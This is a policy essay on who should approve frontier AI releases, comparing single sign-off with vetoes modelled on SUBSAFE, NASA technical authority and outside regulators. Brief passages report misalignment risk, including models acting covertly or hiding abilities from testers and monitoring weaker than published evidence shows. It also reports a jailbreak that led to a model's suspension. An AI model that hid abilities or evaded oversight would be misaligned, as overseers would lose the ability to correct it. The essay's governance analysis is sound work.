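The people who approve releases at OpenAI and Anthropic meet few of these conditions. They don't need a licence to approve an AI model, so they have none to lose. Chief executives answer to their boards and to ordinary company law, and the public would blame them for a disaster, but they also have far more to gain from a successful launch than a QP has from any one batch. Trained substitutes would be the easiest condition to meet, though neither company's published rules set any qualifications for a stand-in. Either company could also promise to announce any unexpected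 change of safety officer, which would be easy to do.

Fixed criteria are much harder to supply. A QP compares a batch with a specification the authorities have already approved. A new model has no complete specification, because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do, and users often find abilities the testers missed. OpenAI sets test scores in advance, but its finding that a model has reached a dangerous level also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A new model is more like a new medicine than a new batch, and QPs don't decide whether a new medicine is safe enough to sell.

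Part of the release decision resembles a QP's work. One trained person could reasonably certify that the version of Larch about to be launched is the one the testers examined, that they ran every required test, and that the safeguards described in the risk assessment are working, because these questions have definite answers. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a different kind of question, and the QP system gives little support for leaving it to one person.

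The medicine industry's system also gives little support for choosing the chief executive. Except where an owner is also the Qualified Person (QP), it separates the person who certifies the batch from the person who wants to sell it. Thompson draws a similar lesson from the Gulf oil spill. The US agency that oversaw the safety of offshore drilling also promoted it, and the government later split the agency up to remove the conflict. An AI company that copied the medicine industry would let a safety officer withhold a certificate, and the chief executive would decide only whether to launch models that the officer had cleared. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is closer to this than anyone at OpenAI, but to match it, the RSO would need to be protected from dismissal by the chief executive.

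### Advisers and boards as a safeguard

The main objection to a single decision-maker is that one person can be wrong, absent or under pressure, and one failure is then enough to release an unsafe model. Supporters can reply that other people correct the decision-maker's mistakes, while responsibility for the decision stays with one person. Advisers supply facts and objections before the decision, and a board can reverse it or dismiss the person who made it.

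How well this works depends largely on when the correction comes. Suppose the decision-maker wrongly approves one unsafe model in ten. A board that reviews every release beforehand and catches half of these mistakes would cut the rate to one in twenty. A board that hears about each release a month later would leave the rate at one in ten, though it might limit the damage. Advisers can object before a release, but this helps only if the decision-maker listens. In 1986, managers overruled the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger. Thompson also warns that each added layer of oversight tends to repeat the work of the one below, which brings back the problem of many hands.

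The threat of blame is also weakest as a deterrent against the disasters that release gates are mainly supposed to prevent. Thompson notes that an organisation's failure can do far more harm than one person could reasonably answer for. A chief executive can lose a job and a reputation over a bad release, but loses about as much whether the release harms a thousand people or a million.

AI companies could test some of these claims. They could plant known flaws in practice release files, give some files to a sole signatory and others to a panel, and compare how many flaws each finds. If sole signatories found more than panels did, the case for one decision-maker would be much stronger. Company records could show how often advisers objected, how often the decision changed as a result, and what later testing revealed when it didn't. If objections usually changed the decision, advice might be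 enough, but if signatories repeatedly overruled warnings that proved correct, that would favour giving advisers a veto. The dates of board reviews would show how often the board sees the papers before a launch.

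## The case for several internal reviewers who can stop a release

If one person decides, everyone knows whom to blame for a bad release, but nobody else can prevent it. A second view is that a company needs at least two independent reviewers, each with a veto. They need to examine different material and have different bosses, because two reviewers who read the same report and answer to the same executive are likely to protect the public less.

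### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers often divide risk management among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggested ways for AI companies to do the same. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks as part of their ordinary work. The second is a risk team that sets methods, gives expert help and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

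Larch's developers would fix the model's tendency to answer dangerous requests, and the risk team would judge whether the fix was good enough. The auditors would check whether the risk team had seen all the test results, and whether anyone had launched a model without consulting that team. Assigning these jobs explicitly helps people notice when each group has assumed that another was covering a risk.

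Schuett made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. They could also slow the company down, and senior managers could capture them. Auditors help only if they can recognise bad practices, which is hard in a field with few settled standards.

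*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the tradeoffs in setting up an audit team. Outside auditors may be more independent than employees, but the company has to trust more people with its secrets. Frequent audits stay relevant as models change, but take more of everyone's time.

In the usual version of the three lines, the risk team can challenge a launch and the auditors can report on it, but management still decides. An annual audit might show the board that the chief executive had ignored the risk team in four launches out of ten, but all four models would already be in use. A company that wants its reviewers to be able to stop a release has to give them that power separately.

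### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

The same idea applies to launching a Minuteman missile. Two officers receive a coded order, and both check it against codes from a safe that neither can open alone. If the codes match, they turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

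The officers are checking that the order is genuine, not that it is wise. If a president ordered an attack because of a false alarm, the codes would match and both officers would be expected to turn their keys. The president doesn't need anyone else's agreement to give the order. Let T stand for a launch that should not happen, O for a genuine but mistaken order, and A and B for misconduct by each officer:

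T = O + A · B

The rule deals well with A and B but does nothing about O, so the smallest failing set still has one member.

An AI company could use the two-person rule to stop a single employee from copying Larch's weights or putting the model on public servers without approval. That would be cheap, and the second person wouldn't need to be an expert on catastrophic risk. But if two people sign a release form only to confirm that the file is complete, the company shouldn't count their signatures as two judgements about safety.

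### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believed a pipe joint had failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests wouldn't delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints, but the Navy let it sail.

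Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It aims to keep seawater out of a submarine and to make sure that the crew can recover if water gets in. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on preventing accidents in complex systems, describes how the programme divides power among three groups:

- Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only from designs that the technical authority accepts.
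- The technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides whether to allow exceptions.
- The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE, carries out audits and can challenge both of the others.

When a shipyard finishes a submarine, the programme manager uses a checklist to collect the records of the work, such as weld forms and test results. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying that work, however well the shipyard did it. The technical authority and the safety office review the records, and the safety office also organises an audit of the submarine. The programme manager then presents everything to a senior officer, with representatives of the other two groups present. Any of the three groups can stop the process until the Navy has resolved the problem. The senior officer checks that all three agree before allowing sea trials, and the Navy holds another review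 before unrestricted operations.

The senior officer who signs for a new submarine is the programme manager's boss, but also needs the agreement of two groups outside that chain of command. Without that requirement, the arrangement would have a serious weakness. NASA (2002), which studied SUBSAFE for lessons about human spaceflight, found that the safety office reported by a separate route to the Chief of Naval Operations and was fairly safe from budget pressure, because there could be no submarine without a certificate. The separation was weaker for submarines already in service, whose programme managers belonged to the same directorate as the safety office.

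### How much does the loss record prove?

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. From then until 2010, it lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme wouldn't have addressed.

The average of one loss every three years makes the improvement look larger than it was, because many of the losses involved early submarines or happened during the Second World War. Leveson lists only three between the end of that war and the start of SUBSAFE, or one every six years. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines by 2010. If losses were independent, the chance of losing no more than one at that rate would be under 1%, so the rate almost certainly fell.

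It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the vetoes. After Thresher, the Navy also improved the system for surfacing in an emergency, installed levers for shutting off flooding from a central panel, and required better records. The independent safety office dates only from September 1985, so the present three-part structure can't explain the first 22 years of the good record. A review soon afterwards found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Until 1986, the Navy audited individual submarines but not the facilities or headquarters responsible for them.

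NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) found that safety was so much a part of ordinary work at Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation, that it didn't need a separate safety office. But critical decisions there required the agreement of the programme manager and all the relevant technical managers. This suggests that requiring several people's consent may matter more than having a separate safety department.

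### Would vetoes stall useful releases?

More vetoes would mean more delays. At the invented error rate used earlier, where each reviewer wrongly refuses one safe model in ten, three reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would hold up 27% of safe models (1 − 0.9³). Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, though, a refusal lasts only until the company resolves the problem. If each of those models were delayed by two weeks, the average delay across all safe models would be just under four days.

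Two weeks may be optimistic for AI. When a submarine reviewer points to a missing weld record, everyone knows what would resolve the objection. A reviewer who suspects that Larch is hiding an ability may not be able to name a test that would remove the suspicion, so the dispute could last months. Reviewers who expect blame for accidents but not for delays also have a reason to refuse too often.

The Navy limits this problem by keeping SUBSAFE narrow. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and reactor safety, and SUBSAFE auditors must base a finding on a clear breach of a requirement or label it as a suggested improvement. An AI company could limit vetoes to the severe harms in its safety policy, so that a reviewer couldn't block Larch for disliking its tone. It could also make the reviewer state which requirement the model fails and what evidence would change the decision. But reviewers then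 couldn't veto a release over a danger missing from the policy, so the company would need a way to add new dangers quickly.

### Are there enough qualified people?

Another objection is that AI companies don't have enough experts to staff separate lines. The Navy had a similar problem after the Cold War. By 1998, the command that runs SUBSAFE was losing about 750 engineers a year, according to NASA's 2002 study. It got permission to hire more engineers than it needed, so that experienced staff could train recent graduates. By 2002 it had hired 1,000, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 he still worried about having enough people to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

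Separate lines don't need two complete sets of staff. A typical SUBSAFE audit team has 20 to 30 people, and Leveson reports that about 80% of them come from other SUBSAFE facilities. An AI company could similarly borrow engineers from another project for a few weeks to check the records and repeat a sample of the tests. Borrowed reviewers would be less independent than permanent ones, because they would soon go back to working for the same managers. The company would also have to choose people whose objections their colleagues took seriously.

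Each line would also need a deputy, so that the company wasn't tempted to release a model without an absent reviewer.

### NASA's technical authority

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA developed a system of technical authority, which separates certain technical judgements from project management. The three kinds of technical authority cover engineering, safety, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the Administrator, the head of the agency, delegates this authority to the people who hold it, and that their funding is independent of the projects they review.

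The separation has limits. NASA (2024), *NASA Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, a directive in force until December 2025, allowed money from a project's sponsors to pay for technical authorities, provided that nobody could use it to influence them. It also required the project manager to agree to the appointment of the project's chief engineer. This may have helped the two work together, but it gave managers a chance to keep out someone they expected to be difficult.

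Suppose an engineer with technical authority thought a valve was unsafe and the project manager disagreed. The engineer could accept the decision or raise a Formal Dissent. If there was time, the two would write down the facts they agreed on, their positions and their recommendations. The dispute would go to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. Managers had to record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who could keep appealing as far as the Administrator.

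During an appeal, the project manager could "proceed at risk" after telling the next level up. That is often reasonable during design work, because engineers can still replace the valve if the appeal succeeds, but it makes much less sense for a launch. Likewise, Larch's developers might safely keep working on a sealed-off version during an appeal, but its release should wait.

NASA's reviewers had a stronger power over exceptions. A project that wanted to ignore a requirement normally needed permission from the organisation that set it, so a manager couldn't waive an engineering standard alone.

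NASA's technical authority, a formal route for objections, was in place throughout the trouble with Boeing's Starliner spacecraft but didn't prevent it. In 2024, Starliner took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a flight planned for 8 to 14 days. Propulsion problems extended the flight to 93 days, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. Aerospace America reported that the agency's investigators found hardware failures, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns that together "posed unacceptable risks to crew safety". These findings don't establish that technical authority failed.

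### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will default, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. Their US supervisors want "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts examine a model critically and get the bank to fix its flaws. Under the supervisors' 2011 guidance, this depended on the reviewers' competence, incentives and influence. The supervisors replaced that guidance in April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced.

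The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the basic idea that reviewers should have suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Developers build and test a model, and reviewers then examine its assumptions and data and compare its predictions with what happened. Reviewers normally do this before the bank first uses the model, and the bank monitors it afterwards. Internal auditors, where they take part, judge the rigor of this process and do not repeat it.

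US law does not require this veto. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The supervisors also think the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised, which is some evidence against insisting on a particular structure.

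Banks may use a model before reviewers have finished if the business need is urgent, but they should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company could similarly let a few hundred trusted customers use Larch while a dispute continued. That would make a veto less disruptive when the risk grows with the number of users, but it wouldn't help much if one customer could do catastrophic damage.

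### The four designs compared

The NASA column describes the rules that ran until December 2025.

| | Two-person rule | SUBSAFE | NASA's technical authority | Effective challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each reviewer sees | The same order or task | Technical authority: designs and exceptions; safety office: work records and audits | The project's daily work, from an engineering, safety or medical viewpoint | The model's design, data, tests and later performance |
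| Who pays and promotes them | The military, usually in the same chain of command | The Navy; for new submarines, the safety office has a separate reporting line | NASA, with protected funding; the project manager has a say in some appointments | The bank, which should manage conflicts of interest |
| Can they stop the work? | Yes, but they should obey a genuine order | Yes, any of the three groups can | They can refuse some exceptions, but a manager may proceed during a dispute | They should have enough influence to bring about changes; no explicit veto |
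| Default | Nothing happens without both people | The submarine waits | The manager can choose to proceed | The model usually waits, except in urgent cases |
| Who can overrule them, and with what record? | Nobody present can act alone; no appeal process | The senior officer needs everyone's agreement; the Navy keeps the evidence for the submarine's life | Higher managers, up to the Administrator, with a written decision | The bank decides; its documents can track recommendations and exceptions |

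SUBSAFE is the best example to follow here for irreversible releases, because its reviewers examine different things and any disagreement among them delays the submarine. NASA's written appeals would be a useful addition. SUBSAFE is also the hardest to copy, since the Navy's standards draw on decades of submarine designs and AI companies have nothing comparable.

### Ending overrides at OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This would give the SAG a veto like the one SUBSAFE's reviewers have, but the people who produced the evidence would still hold most of it.

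A company could deal with this by adding a small assurance team that reports to the board. The SAG would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The assurance team would check that the testers had run the right tests on the right version of the model and reported all the results, and it could stop the release if they hadn't.

Let T again stand for the release of an unsafe model. D and G are wrong approvals by the chief executive and the SAG. M is a mistake in the evidence that a careful checker could find, and Q is the assurance team's failure to find it. H is a flaw that nobody in the company could detect with current methods, such as a dangerous ability that appears in none of its tests. The expression is then:

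T = H + M · Q + D · G

M or D alone can now be enough to allow an unsafe model to be released. With both vetoes, neither would be enough without a second failure. H would still be a single point of failure.

The company would also need a way to settle a lasting disagreement. If the chief executive had the final word, they could still override a reviewer's refusal. A better rule would let only the board set aside a refusal, before launch and with written reasons sent to the reviewer. OpenAI's published framework, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to tell the board that leadership has rejected the SAG's advice.

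## The case for approval from outside the company

Even if a company gave vetoes to its safety officer, advisory group and assurance team, they would all still work for an organisation that wants to launch. The chief executive usually has a say in their budgets, promotions and dismissals. Reporting to the board helps, but directors also have duties to the company, which loses sales when a release is delayed. A third view of sign-off is that releasing a dangerous model should require approval from someone the company can't appoint, pay or dismiss.

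Suppose three of Larch's internal reviewers each hold a veto. Let A, B and C be their separate mistakes, and let K be pressure from the chief executive that makes all three give way:

T = K + A · B · C

A fourth internal reviewer would do nothing about K. Now suppose the release also needs an outsider's approval, and let P be a wrong approval by the outsider:

T = P · (K + A · B · C)

If someone outside the company must also approve a release, pressure from the chief executive is no longer enough to get a model released. This safeguard works only if the pressure can't reach the outsider too, so the company must not be able to choose a friendlier one. Misleading test results could still fool everyone, including the outsider.

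Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy says the best eventual arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### Comment, audit and permission

Outsiders can have very different amounts of power over a release. An outside expert may comment, by reading a company's evidence and publishing an opinion on it. An outsider may also audit the company, by checking its conduct or claims against a standard, for example whether it ran every test its policy requires. Only a requirement for permission, which means the company can't release the model until the outsider agrees, adds someone to the smallest failing set.

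Outside comment already exists, and METR's work at Anthropic is the most developed example. Audits are just beginning. Anthropic commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could keep the promise by signing a contract that day.

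Required approval before release is the rarest form of outside oversight. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require some public services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, though the authorities focus largely on unlawful and political content. Neither the European Union nor the United States legally requires companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

### METR's October review

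Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic argues in the report that misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Among other reasons, it considers its models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if it were wrong about the misalignment.

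Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

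METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. An approver who remembered only that METR had found the risk low could easily assume the same of a later model, even if the reason no longer held.

The internal version also included some examples, withheld from the public by Anthropic, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would have been too optimistic, so an outside reviewer who sees only what a company publishes may be of limited use.

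METR could not have stopped the models from being put into use, because its review appeared 97 days after the date the report covered, and by then they had been in use for at least that long. Anthropic, by contrast, could have blocked publication of the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions. Anthropic acted well on this occasion, but this doesn't show what it would have done if the review had found the risk high.

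Outside comment can still affect what a company writes, though revising a report is much easier than withdrawing a model. METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automating research and development. In May, METR issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### More access and more redactions

Five days before the October review, Anthropic announced better terms for future reviews. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

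The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An approver would want to know that before a release, because an early warning is meant to prompt action while there is time.

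METR reported in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. The public therefore got a better-informed opinion than in October but could check less of the reasoning behind it.

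Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, so companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

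Another critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is the wrong body for the job because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The first two points are matters of degree, and Gyges was writing in September, before the new access began. The third is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave the access voluntarily and no law requires it to continue.

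### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

The Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter terms for what Anthropic calls a full external review. The reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A company veto like the one over METR's October review would break that rule.

The policy also bars the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of someone at Anthropic, but the policy still allows friendships and shared offices. METR has disclosed ties of these kinds, according to Gyges, who quotes its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of them.

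Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic gives the example of avoiding a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Taken literally, that would allow a firm that earned four-fifths of its income from AI developers. Anthropic's October announcement seems stricter, since it rules out evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally.

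Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide alone that the redactions go that far. But the bar for "highly capable" is high, because Anthropic must conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is probably helping to double the pace of progress. METR's November review suggests that outsiders and the company can disagree on such questions.

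The LTBT can partly make up for that. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions are met, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. This gives a body outside management some control over who examines the company, which is more than most internal audit teams could offer. However, the review may be private, and requesting one doesn't pause a release.

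A full review also comes late. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board gets the report. The chief executive and RSO have normally approved the report before it reaches the board. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and LTBT begin theirs, and may later require it. That would help, but to influence a release, reviewers need to report before the chief executive and RSO decide.

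### What the law requires

European and Californian law already requires companies to organise and disclose their safety work, but lets them decide whether to release a model. In the EU, many companies show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing and managing severe risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for assuring the board that it is adequate. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties would make it harder to leave a safety officer without a budget, but the code doesn't give that officer a veto.

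Signatories also have to write a safety report before putting a model on the European market, and normally have to send it to the European Commission's AI Office by the time of the launch. They don't have to wait for an answer. The Commission's powers apply mostly afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

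California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also release a report summarising their risk assessments and how outsiders were involved in them. They must report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a major launch.

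Three proposals from members of the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

| | Status in December 2026 | Approval needed before release? | Who outside the company can stop a model? |
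|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Nobody under this law |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No | The Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No licence, but government evaluators test the model first | The Commerce Secretary |

Under a licensing system, a model waits for approval by default, unless Congress decides to treat a regulator's silence after a deadline as consent. The FRONTIER Act would let releases go ahead by default. In the version members introduced in July, private firms called independent verification organisations would examine developers, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton (2026) points out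 in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that nobody would have to decide whether to block a model before the public gets it.

The SAFE AI Act lies between the other two. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against government standards before the companies used the models internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

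### The Fable 5 directive

The US government has already stopped a released model without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials who weren't involved in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials set off the crackdown.

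The government later lifted the restrictions. It didn't explain why, or say what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

A serious jailbreak can be a good reason to withdraw a model quickly, and the episode shows that an outside authority can do so. But Sexton says the order wasn't based on a systematic evaluation or any finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Department of War by then, so it is reasonable to ask, as Sexton does, whether the government was punishing the company, but the known facts don't settle the question.

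Fault trees apply to wrongful blocks as well as wrongful releases. If a few officials can suspend a model based on one report, without independent tests or a published standard, then one mistaken or self-interested report may be enough to take a safe model away from everyone who uses it. A competitor would have an obvious motive to supply one. A regulator could reduce this risk by independently reproducing a reported jailbreak and checking whether it also works on similar models. It could still suspend the model briefly during these tests.

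### Staff, access and standards

The most practical objection to outside approval is that governments can't yet do it well. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models when companies volunteer them, would probably do this job. Sexton considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments and wants at least $100 million a year. Private evaluators may soon have far more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Together, that is about $400 million a year, more than 25 times CAISI's budget.

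Private firms could do the testing for a regulator, but the developers they examine would usually be paying them. The US aviation regulator saved on staff by delegating much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and the regulator assigned the testing firms, so that a firm couldn't win more business by being lenient.

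Time is also short. Companies release frontier models every few months, while US drug regulators can take years over a decision. Evaluators who work inside the company could begin during training, so they wouldn't start from nothing when the company asked for approval. They would need a legal right to the company's evidence, because an assessor whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason not to upset it.

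Even a well-funded regulator would lack an agreed standard to apply. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that researchers need to produce and publish much more evidence before it makes sense to talk about auditing them. This is a strong argument against a regulator that certifies models as safe, but a weaker one against narrower approval. An outsider could already do the factual checks suggested earlier for an assurance team, such as confirming that the company is launching the version it tested, and refuse permission if the model failed one.

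### Could a single regulator fail?

Replacing one chief executive with one regulator would only move the single point of failure. Officials can be careless, come to sympathise with the industry, or give in to political pressure. The heads of drug agencies have sometimes overruled their own scientific staff.

A regulator's approval should therefore come on top of the company's own. The company might start to rely on the regulator and stop checking its own models carefully. If it did, the expression at the start of this section would reduce to T = P, and one wrong approval would be enough to release an unsafe model. When it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. A law could enforce that responsibility by keeping companies liable for harm from approved models.

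An extra veto makes wrongful blocks more likely, and Fable 5 gives companies reason to worry about who would use it. Sexton suggests making any decision to block a model time-limited and reversible where possible, and publishing as much of the evaluation as practical. A right of appeal to a court would also help. Several competing verification firms would be less exposed to political pressure than one agency, but developers could then choose the most lenient firm.

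### Models that never reach the public

A regulator that examined only public releases would not have seen Model 2, Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July, because the company was using it only internally. It would also have missed the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. In September 2026, the AI policy group ARI and other organisations asked US Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally (ARI, 2026).

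Current rules on internal use are weak. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it isn't clear how far the Commission could police a model that stays inside a company. Under SB 53, large developers send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state doesn't sign off on that use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a criticism that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

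Supporters of outside approval can answer by requiring it earlier. The SAFE AI Act would do this by having government evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally. Anthropic already has a review process before internal deployment, so an outsider could join that review and hold a veto.

Companies would object that researchers try out new versions constantly and can't wait for an official to approve each one. A law could exempt small experiments in sealed environments and require approval only before a model gets broad access to the company's code, its networks or the training of other models. The regulator would still have to check the public version later, because its safeguards may be different and far more people will try to get around them.

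## Do extra reviewers catch different mistakes?

Requiring approval from several internal reviewers, or from an outsider, makes sense only if the extra people notice things the others miss. One argument for a single decision-maker is that a second person reading the same file will mostly make the same mistakes, and may make the first person less careful. Whether extra reviewers help depends largely on how much their mistakes overlap. Nobody seems to have measured this at an AI company, but studies of nurses and radiologists give some idea of what to expect.

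### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If two reviewers each miss the danger in one unsafe model out of ten, both miss it only 1% of the time, provided that their misses are unrelated. But some misses have a common cause. Let p be the chance that one reviewer misses the danger, and β (beta) the share of misses that have a common cause. The chance that both reviewers miss it is then about:

((1 − β)p)² + βp

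The squared part covers separate mistakes that happen to coincide, and βp covers the common cause. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the sum is 0.0064 + 0.02, or 2.6%. With a third reviewer, the squared part becomes a cube but βp stays the same, so the total falls only to about 2.1%, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 2%.

Reducing the overlap works better than adding reviewers. If β were 0.1, two reviewers would both miss the danger 1.8% of the time, less often than a hundred reviewers would all miss it with β at 0.2. In *Fallibility in human organizations*, Sah (1991) mentions a theorem that enough unreliable parts can make a perfectly reliable system, but notes that this takes infinitely many parts and so an infinite cost. If the parts share a weakness, even infinitely many can't make the system perfectly reliable.

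Extra vetoes also block more safe models. In the table, each reviewer is assumed to miss 10% of unsafe models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones.

| Who must approve | Unsafe models released if misses are unrelated | Unsafe models released if a fifth of misses have a common cause | Safe models blocked if wrongful refusals are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 2.6% | 19% |
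| All of three | 0.1% | 2.1% | 27% |
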